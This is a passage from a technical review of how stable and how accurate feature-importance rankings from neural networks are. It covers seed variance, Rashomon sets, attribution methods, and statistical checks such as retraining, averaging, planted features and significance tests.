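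The number of equally accurate networks in a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much their rankings differ. Varying the starting weights of the tabular networks often produced the smallest sets, because accuracy varied more between runs, but the rankings within them differed the most. On images, raising the tolerance admitted many more networks but hardly changed the overlap between their rankings.

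The networks' predictions also varied. For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, at least two networks in the set gave different labels. The chance of finding such a pair grows with the number of networks, so two typical networks may have disagreed on fewer pictures. Still, the result shows that networks with similar accuracy can compute noticeably different functions. At least some of their excess risk is therefore substantial, and the differences between their rankings cannot all come from interchangeable inputs.

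### Text classifiers and fine-tuned language models

Madhyastha and Jain (2019) found similar instability in text classifiers. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, they trained small networks with ten seeds on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. On average, 40% to 60% of the words ranked most important differed between seeds. They relied mainly on attention weights, which do not reliably show which words a network uses, but saw similar patterns with gradients and LIME.

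Large pretrained models have less freedom to vary, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 language models on each of their datasets. The seed controlled the data order, the dropout and the starting weights of the small final classification layer. They selected models of equivalent accuracy, chose texts that all these models classified alike, and calculated attribution scores with layer-wise relevance propagation. They measured stability as the average correlation between one model's scores and the mean scores of the others.

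In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the class. Stability was nearly perfect, and the name received the highest scores. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but stability for that class fell to about 0.7.

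Averaging many models removes most of their noise, so a single model correlates more strongly with the mean than with another single model. If the noise is independent, the correlation between two models is roughly the square of their correlation with the mean, so a correlation of 0.7 with the mean implies only about 0.5 between two models.

These attribution methods can credit only words that are present, so they have no good way to show that a missing word decided the answer. Here the models probably used the same rule, and the scores may vary because of the method's limits. Stability also differed significantly between two realistic tasks: separating astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts, and separating news reports from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the texts also differed in length and language.

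Taken with the tabular experiments, these results suggest that rankings are most stable when one input decides the answer and has no substitute.

### Experiments in which rankings agreed

Some retrained networks agree closely on which inputs matter. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained six architectures to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. They trained ten versions of each, varying the seed and the division of the data. Within an architecture, the average correlation between Grad-CAM maps was 0.78 to 0.99, and the top-k overlap for the most important 5% of pixels was roughly 58% to 90%.

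These results conflict less with the low consistency in other studies than they might seem to. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the pretrained layers of each network frozen and retrained only the small part that turns those layers' output into a rating. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which were the same in all ten versions, so only their weighting could change. Grad-CAM was also the most stable method in the experiments of Woerl and colleagues, who trained their networks from random starting weights.

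Attributions were reproducible within each architecture but agreed much less between architectures. Across architectures, Grad-CAM maps had low to moderate correlations, and when the researchers measured importance by masking patches of pixels, the correlations were close to zero for almost every pair.

Tabular data show a related pattern. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings for cases where the models made the same prediction. The table gives the average rank correlation and the share of comparisons with a correlation below 0.5.

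| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Models of two different kinds | 0.51–0.53 | 40–49% |

Models of the same kind agreed more than models of different kinds, but two neural networks agreed only slightly more than a neural network and a linear model did.

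Different kinds of model may sometimes disagree because one fits the data worse than the others. In the same study's main experiment, on 24 datasets, logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy, compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree-based models. Logistic regression cannot represent interactions between features unless the modeller adds them, so on some datasets it may have missed inputs that matter in combination. Two models can make the same prediction for a case and still differ in this way, because a model can get that case right while missing a pattern that matters elsewhere.

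### Whether the disagreement comes from local minima

Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement between neural networks to different local optima, and Madhyastha and Jain offer a similar explanation, but neither study tested its explanation. The main argument for it is that models with a convex loss are much more stable. The support vector machine had a consistency of 0.94, and linear models had the highest agreement in the comparison of SHAP rankings.

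For a closer comparison, Woerl and colleagues changed one network step by step and trained 20 copies of each version on small pictures of clothing. The versions had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. The simplest had a convex loss and by far the highest signal-to-noise ratios. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, lowered the ratio sharply. More layers also lowered it, while more filters raised it.

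A model is stable under retraining if its loss has a single best solution and training reaches it. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this. The linear model with two rain gauges has a convex loss, but its ranking of the gauges still depends on its starting weights. The Lasso is also convex, but Caraker and colleagues point out that which feature it keeps from a correlated group can depend on how the software breaks ties. The standard loss of a support vector machine, by contrast, determines one best decision function for a given dataset, so a new seed changes almost nothing.

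Depth also increased the noise in linear networks, which had no ReLUs or max-pooling. Laurent and von Brecht's theorem on linear networks makes bad local minima an unlikely cause of this part of the noise, although it doesn't cover convolutions. Another possible cause is that depth can preserve a small initial difference that a single layer would make negligible, as in the calculation with two layers and two gauges.

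Woerl and colleagues say that their results fit two explanations. The runs may reach different local minima, or training may amplify small numerical differences. Both can be true, because a tiny difference early in training may grow until two runs end at different minima. When they gave all the networks the same starting weights and varied only the other random choices, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so most of the noise remained. The starting weights are therefore not the only source of the noise, but this result fits both explanations.

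Even if the runs end at different local minima, those minima may not be bad. In the small ReLU networks where researchers confirmed bad local minima, failed runs ended with a higher loss than successful ones, but the image networks that ranked their inputs differently had nearly the same accuracy. They may have reached different good solutions, or they may all have fallen short of a better one by a similar amount, and comparing them with one another cannot show which.

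Stability doesn't show that a ranking is correct either. Linear regression has a convex loss, but on a large sample from the worked example, where the target is $x_1+3x_2x_3$, it would wrongly rank $x_1$ first every time.

Two of the six architectures that Re Depaolini and Hasson tested give more realistic examples. ResNet152 produced almost identical maps in all ten versions, with an average correlation of 0.99, but had the largest prediction error. VGG16 was equally consistent and predicted the authenticity ratings moderately well, but its predictions were almost unrelated to authenticity after the researchers accounted for people's ratings of image quality. The network had learned to use quality as a proxy for authenticity, much as the agronomist's network used umbrella sales, and retraining it with a new seed produced the same proxy and nearly the same map.

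## What each check on a ranking can and cannot show

Someone with a trained network and a relevance ranking rarely knows the best predictor, but can still test the ranking in several ways. The quickest check takes minutes, and the slowest takes many training runs. Which checks to run depends on whether the likely problem is a poor fit, several equally good fits or a faulty attribution method.

### Comparing the network's error with other errors

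The easiest check compares the network's held-out error with the error of a model that always predicts the average, the error of a strong model of another kind, and an estimate of the noise floor, which is the error that even $f^*$ would make.

*Permutation feature importance*, part of the guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that features of low importance to a bad model "could be very important for a good model". It recommends measuring held-out performance before calculating any importance. In its example, a linear regression on diabetes data has an $R^2$ of 0.356 on held-out patients, which the guide treats as far enough above chance to continue. Only four inputs have importances more than two standard deviations above zero, the highest being a blood measurement called s5 (0.204) and body mass index (0.176).

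However, a network can beat a trivial model and still have misleading attributions. The stuck network that relied on the proxy $x_4$ had a higher $R^2$, 42.4%, but its attributions gave no credit to the two inputs that mattered most.

A strong model of another kind sets a higher bar. For the target $x_1+3x_2x_3$, the network with two inactive units has an error of 9, against 10 for the average. A decision tree with one leaf for each of the eight input combinations would reach an error near 0 with enough data, which exposes the network's failure. If the target were $x_1$ plus noise of ±3, the tree would do no better than the network. The comparison therefore separates two cases that look identical from the network's own error and attributions. Since no model $g$ can beat $f^*$,

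$$\mathrm{Err}(\hat f)-\mathrm{Err}(g)\;\le\;\mathrm{Err}(\hat f)-\mathrm{Err}(f^*),$$

and the gap between the two models is a lower limit on the network's excess risk, apart from sampling error. A tie is less informative, because both models may have missed the same pattern.

When several cases have identical inputs, the variance of their outcomes directly estimates the noise floor, the error that no model can remove. In the example with ±1 inputs, this variance is 0 for the exact target and 9 for the noisy one. If the estimated floor were 1.2 and the held-out error 1.3, the excess risk would be about 0.1, and the bound on observational Shapley values would certify any lead above 0.45.

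Few datasets contain enough repeated inputs to estimate the noise floor, and a network's own error is a poor substitute. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that held-out error is the sum of the noise floor, the excess risk and a sampling error that shrinks as the test set grows. More test data therefore makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the excess risk from it.

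Comparing networks' errors can't show that equally good networks use different inputs, as with the two rain gauges, and it doesn't test the attribution method.

### Retraining with several seeds

The next check is to train the same architecture several times with different seeds and compare the rankings. Useful figures to report are the average top-k overlap between pairs of networks and the standard deviation of each feature's rank.

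The test cases should stay the same for every model. When Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models and gave each a different test set, 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order. With one fixed test set, 23% did, so more than a third of the apparent instability came from the changing test cases.

Both figures should be compared with chance. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) ranked genes in data on interferon beta, an immune protein, and measured how much each gene's percentile rank varied between seeds. For integrated gradients, the typical standard deviation was about 0.1, compared with the 0.278 expected from unrelated rankings. The paper calls the rankings reproducible, and they are far from random. But in a list of 1,000 genes, a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 100 places, which is too imprecise for choosing ten genes to study in a laboratory.

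Agreement over the whole list can also be much higher than agreement about individual cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found that SHAP rankings from elite football data had an average rank correlation between seeds of 0.909 for a neural network and 0.990 for a random forest. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021), retrained models for German credit applicants shared little more than one top-ranked attribute on average. In the same study, two models' attributions for the same person were usually only two to three times as similar as one model's attributions for randomly chosen people.

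Retraining can reveal a poor solution if some runs reach a better one. If each run gets stuck with probability $p$, all $m$ runs get stuck with probability $p^m$. In Safran and Shamir's small networks, 35% of runs got stuck with ten neurons, so five runs would all get stuck only 0.5% of the time. With 20 neurons, 94% got stuck, and even 20 runs would all get stuck 29% of the time. Recording each run's error beside its ranking is useful because a run with a clearly lower error suggests that the others ended at poor solutions.

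A few runs give only a rough estimate. When Apicella and colleagues estimated what share of their networks came close to the best one, the estimate's typical standard deviation was 0.097 with ten networks and 0.032 with 100.

If every training run makes the same mistake, the rankings will agree. They will also agree if the attribution method ignores the network. Guided Backprop produces nearly the same map when the network's weights are random, so it could easily pass a check that compares rankings across runs.

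### Averaging over retrained networks

Once several networks exist, averaging their scores costs almost nothing. Suppose the score of one feature has a standard deviation of $s$ between independent runs and a bias of $b$, the error that the runs share. The average over $m$ networks then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{m}.$$

The random part of the error falls with the square root of the number of networks, so halving it takes four times as many networks. Adding networks doesn't change the shared error $b$.

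For example, if the correct score is 1 and the networks' scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a 95% confidence interval would typically run from 0.39 to 0.81 with 16 networks and from 0.52 to 0.68 with 100. Neither interval includes the correct score, and adding networks makes the wrong score look more certain.

Real networks usually learn from the same limited data, so their errors aren't independent. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, use a corrected variance for models refitted to resampled data:

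$$\left(\frac1m+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)\hat s^2,$$

where $\hat s^2$ is the variance of the scores between refits. With 15 refits and an 80/20 split of the data, the correction makes the interval more than twice as wide. They describe it as an improvement that holds exactly only under strong assumptions, and they follow earlier advice to use 15 refits.

Missing data provides a realistic example of a shared error. In one study, researchers used boosted trees to predict the quality of 1,599 red wines, then deleted 40% of the values and filled each gap with the variable's average. The mean squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of alcohol, the top-ranked input, fell drastically. That importance score was already an average over 15 refits, so averaging had not corrected the error.

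*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found the same pattern in predictions. In networks with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, the individual networks and their average had the same bias. Larger networks reduced the bias for large target values by up to a factor of 100. Errors from the attribution method can also remain after averaging. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) pooled attributions from ten language models trained with different seeds and found that they favored certain words and positions. These preferences differed between attribution methods, so at least some of the bias came from the methods.

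The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. Suppose an irrelevant gene's scores vary around zero between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the researcher takes absolute values first, the average stays near 0.4 however many networks there are. If she first averages each patient's signed scores across 25 networks and then takes absolute values, the average falls to about 0.08.

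For gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, averaging the signed scores is the same as explaining a single model that averages the networks' predictions. This isn't true of every importance score, and Paillard and colleagues argue that explaining the averaged model is generally better. Under squared error, with $\bar f$ for the average of the networks $f_1,\dots,f_m$,

$$E\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m E\big[(f_r-f^*)^2\big]-\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m E\big[(f_r-\bar f)^2\big].$$

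The averaged model's excess risk is therefore lower than the networks' average excess risk whenever the networks differ. For the target $x_1+x_2$, if half the networks have learned only $x_1$ and half only $x_2$, each has an error of 1, but the average of their predictions has an error of ½. The importance of $x_1$ here is the rise in error after retraining without it. The retrained networks learn $x_2$ and have an error of 1, so $x_1$ has an importance of 0 for every original network, and the average of these scores is also 0. For the averaged model, its importance is ½, which is closer to the correct value of 1. If all the networks had learned the same thing, averaging their predictions would change neither the error nor the importance.

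Averaging is most useful when several good networks divide the credit between inputs arbitrarily. Averaging the scores over many random starts gives the two rain gauges equal credit, as it should. Caraker and colleagues found that scores on artificial data settled after about 25 models. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) applies the same idea to boosted trees and says it should also work for neural networks, but leaves testing that to future research.

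### Retraining on part of the inputs

A more direct way to test whether the top-ranked inputs predict the target best is to train one new model on them alone and another on the rest, then compare the models' errors. Breiman made a similar comparison with the hepatitis data and found that the top two variables from a logistic regression predicted worse than a single variable that a random forest ranked high.

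In the worked example, the network with two inactive units ranks $x_1$ first. A model trained on $x_1$ alone has an error of 9, while a good model trained on $x_2$ and $x_3$ has an error of 1. Together, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are far more useful for predicting the target, so the ranking must be wrong about the target. But if the retrained network also settles on a poor solution, its error on $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 10, and the check doesn't reveal that the ranking is wrong. Using a different kind of model for the retraining makes this less likely.

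Removing inputs one at a time can make redundant inputs look unimportant. Removing either rain gauge leaves the error at 0 because the other still predicts perfectly, but removing both raises it to 1. Permutation importance can have the same problem. Scikit-learn's guide includes a dataset of breast tumours in which nearly every input looks unimportant because so many are correlated, and it suggests grouping correlated inputs and keeping one from each group.

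Another check is to remove whole groups of features. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) studies predictions of students' performance from 13 named features, and removes the features by theme as well as by rank. If question difficulty is the most important theme, removing every feature related to it should reduce the model's performance the most.

Hooker and Mentch recommend removing inputs and retraining because this avoids making predictions on impossible combinations of values. But the retrained model may use its inputs differently from the original network. If removing the top-ranked inputs barely affects the error, other inputs may be substituting for them, the original network may have been poor, or the attribution method may have failed. The test can't distinguish these explanations without further evidence.

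### Planting features in similar data

The most demanding of the five checks measures how often the whole procedure finds the right inputs. The researcher keeps the real inputs, with all their correlations, but replaces the target with an artificial one calculated from a few chosen inputs. She adds noise until the network predicts the artificial target about as well as the real one. She then trains the network, ranks the inputs and counts how many of the chosen ones reach the top $k$. She repeats this with different sets of chosen inputs.

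The geneticist could choose two genes at random and define an artificial disease that occurs when exactly one of them is active. If she repeated this 50 times and both genes reached the top 20 in five of the repetitions, the estimated chance of finding such a pair would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. If a real pair were missing from her top 20, that would then be very weak evidence that the pair doesn't matter.

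The artificial target has to resemble the real one in more than how accurately the network predicts it. With two inactive units, the network explains 10% of the variance of $x_1+3x_2x_3$. A researcher who planted $x_1$ plus enough noise to give the same 10% would recover the planted input every time and wrongly trust the original ranking. Planting a product of two inputs would reveal the problem. Because nobody knows the real pattern, planting several kinds of pattern is safer.

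Correlation between inputs can also distort a ranking, especially in small samples. In one simulation, Hooker and Mentch gave two correlated inputs smaller effects than three others. In small samples, any correlation made the pair rank above the other three. With weak correlation the error disappeared as the sample grew, but with strong correlation it persisted even with 5,000 cases. A test with independent inputs would not have revealed this error, because networks trained on independent inputs ranked all ten correctly.

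A version that needs much less computation adds columns of random numbers to the real inputs, as scikit-learn's guide does with *Titanic* passenger data. If a real input ranks below a random column, the ranking provides no evidence that the input matters. This check catches undeserved credit but can't show which important inputs the network has missed.

Planting tests the network and the attribution method together, so a low recovery rate doesn't show which is at fault.

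### Importance for the best predictor

Some methods don't try to explain a particular network at all. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the importance of a group of inputs $S$ as the predictive performance lost when the best predictor can't use them:

$$\psi_S=V(f^*)-V(f^*_{-S}).$$

Here $V$ is a measure such as $R^2$, accuracy or AUC, and $f^*_{-S}$ is the best predictor without the inputs in $S$. To estimate $\psi_S$, the researcher trains one model on all the inputs and another without those in $S$, then compares their performance on held-out data. Cross-fitting, which rotates the held-out part, makes the confidence intervals more reliable. In simulations with random forests, 95% intervals included the correct importance about 95% of the time with cross-fitting, but not without it.

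When an importance is exactly zero, the errors of the two models can cancel and make the usual confidence interval invalid. To test for zero importance, Williamson and colleagues therefore evaluate the two models on separate parts of the data.

The definition doesn't depend on a particular model, but the estimate does. For $R^2$, using $\hat f$ in place of $f^*$ lowers the measured performance by

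$$\frac{E[(\hat f-f^*)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

the excess risk as a share of the target's variance. The width of a confidence interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the excess risk must shrink faster than that. As the excess risk is a squared distance, $\hat f$ has to approach $f^*$ faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 cases, this suggests that the excess risk should be well below 1% of the target's variance.

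In the worked example, the correct importances of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. If the network gets stuck with both units inactive each time, the estimates are 0.1, 0 and 0, and a larger sample won't improve them. Paillard and colleagues think neural networks are unlikely to converge fast enough when there are many inputs, though simpler underlying structure in the data may help somewhat. Their analysis drops the speed requirement but still assumes that the model's loss approaches that of $f^*$ as the data grow, and a permanently stuck network violates that assumption.

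Williamson and colleagues reduce the risk by combining many kinds of model, weighted by how well they predict new cases. They applied this approach to data on 611 viruses and 13 groups of genetic features to study which parts of HIV make it vulnerable to the antibody VRC01. They measured how much each group added to geographic information alone, so a group could not look useless just because another contained the same information. The top five groups had p-values between $7\times10^{-9}$ and $8\times10^{-6}$. The highest-ranked group contained the sites where the virus attaches to human cells, which agrees with laboratory experiments.

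### Importance across many good models

Another approach is to report how much an input's importance varies over the Rashomon set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure a model's reliance on an input as

$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{expected loss after scrambling the input}}{\text{expected loss}}.$$

A value of 1 means that scrambling the input doesn't change the loss, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of these values across all models whose loss is within a set tolerance of a reference model's.

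With noise of variance ¼ added to the harvest in the example of the two identical rain gauges, the model $ax_1+(1-a)x_2$ has an error of ¼ for every $a$, and its reliance on the first gauge is $1+8a^2$. For weights between 0 and 1, reliance on each gauge therefore ranges from 1 to 9, so a good model can ignore either gauge or rely on it heavily. If the lowest value for an input were well above 1, every good model in the class would rely on that input.

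A poor reference model makes the range less useful, though not necessarily wrong. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class that does at least as well as the reference, including any better ones, so a reference network stuck at a poor solution would give a range that is too wide. But the range is sure to cover the better models only if the researcher can search the whole class. Fisher and colleagues describe calculating the range for neural networks as an open problem, because even finding the network with the lowest training loss is unsolved.

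The range can also change greatly from one sample to another. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues resampled a dataset of 124 cases 500 times, and the number of good decision trees varied from ten to more than 10,000. On a scale where 0 means unimportant, one variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The variable therefore appeared necessary to good models only in the second sample.

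One remedy is to find all the good models in each resampled dataset, calculate the variable's importance in each model, and average the resulting distributions over the datasets. In four simulations with planted variables, this method and four others, including three based on random forests, separated relevant from irrelevant variables perfectly. The new method estimated the size of the importance better than the others, and its intervals contained the correct value 95% of the time.

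The theory behind the method assumes that models close to the true process in loss are also close to it in variable importance. For a poorly fitted network, that assumption is much of what is in question. Donnelly and colleagues show that it is realistic for linear and additive models. Their method works for model classes where software can list or describe every good model, such as small decision trees, but they don't offer a version for neural networks.

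They also applied it to 14,614 cells infected with HIV and found that a little-studied gene, LINC00486, had a 78.4% probability of being important to a good model. That is a useful lead for an experiment, but the correct ranking is unknown, so the result can't be checked against it.

### Significance tests for rankings

A ranking can also change because software calculates scores from random samples. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test whether the top feature truly scores higher than all the others for that model. If it does, they test the second, and so on until a test fails. The features that pass are in the correct order with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee assumes that the scores are unbiased, independent and roughly normally distributed.

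The diabetes regression shows how little this check can establish. The scores of s5 and body mass index were 0.204 and 0.176, with standard deviations of 0.050 and 0.048 over 30 shuffles. If the shuffles are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.03. So s5 ranks first for this model and these patients. We can't infer whether s5 would rank first in a model with an $R^2$ above 0.356. The ranking may not even hold for new patients, because *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) found that the choice of cases caused more variation than the shuffling. The paper's intervals can account for only one of these sources of variation at a time.

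*Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen, Tang and Allen, 2025) criticizes the assumptions of normality and independence. Its method, RAMPART, refits a model to many random subsets of cases and inputs, averages the ranks, drops the lower half of the inputs and repeats. RAMPART recovers the correct top $k$ with high probability if, among other conditions, the underlying procedure ranks the more important of two inputs higher more than half the time. But the correct top $k$ depends on the chosen model and importance score, so a bad model can define the wrong target.

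Using random subsets of inputs also makes combinations harder to find. If two genes are predictive only together, and each subset contains 100 of 1,000 genes, about 90% of the subsets that include one of the pair will lack the other. Early rounds could therefore discard both genes.

### Which failures each check can detect

Of the five checks, only planting features tests the attribution method against a known answer. A user also needs tests of the method itself, such as randomizing the network's weights. *TRIP* (2025) offers a test for permutation importance scores that are misleading because inputs depend on one another. On a wine dataset, the test's p-values were lowest for the inputs whose ordinary scores most exceeded their conditional scores, including alcohol and colour intensity.

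| Check | Poor fit | Several good fits | Faulty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error compared with other models and a noise floor | detects it if another model does better or the floor is known | misses it | misses it |
| Retraining with several seeds | detects it only if some runs do better | detects it if the runs find different solutions | usually misses it |
| Averaging over networks | reduces random errors, keeps shared ones | evens out arbitrary differences | keeps the method's bias |
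| Retraining on part of the inputs | detects it if the new model learns what the first one missed | redundant inputs look unimportant | can't separate it from the other failures |
| Planted features | detects it for patterns like the planted ones | detects it if the planted inputs have substitutes | detects it, but can't separate it from a poor fit |
| Importance for the best predictor | assumes a nearly perfect fit | avoids dependence on one model, but redundant inputs can score zero | uses no attribution method |
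| Range over the Rashomon set | needs a search that can find good models | detects it | inherits faults in the importance score |
| Rashomon importance distribution | assumes that low loss brings correct importance | detects it | inherits faults in the importance score |
| Significance tests for one model's ranking | miss it | miss it | detect only sampling noise in the scores |
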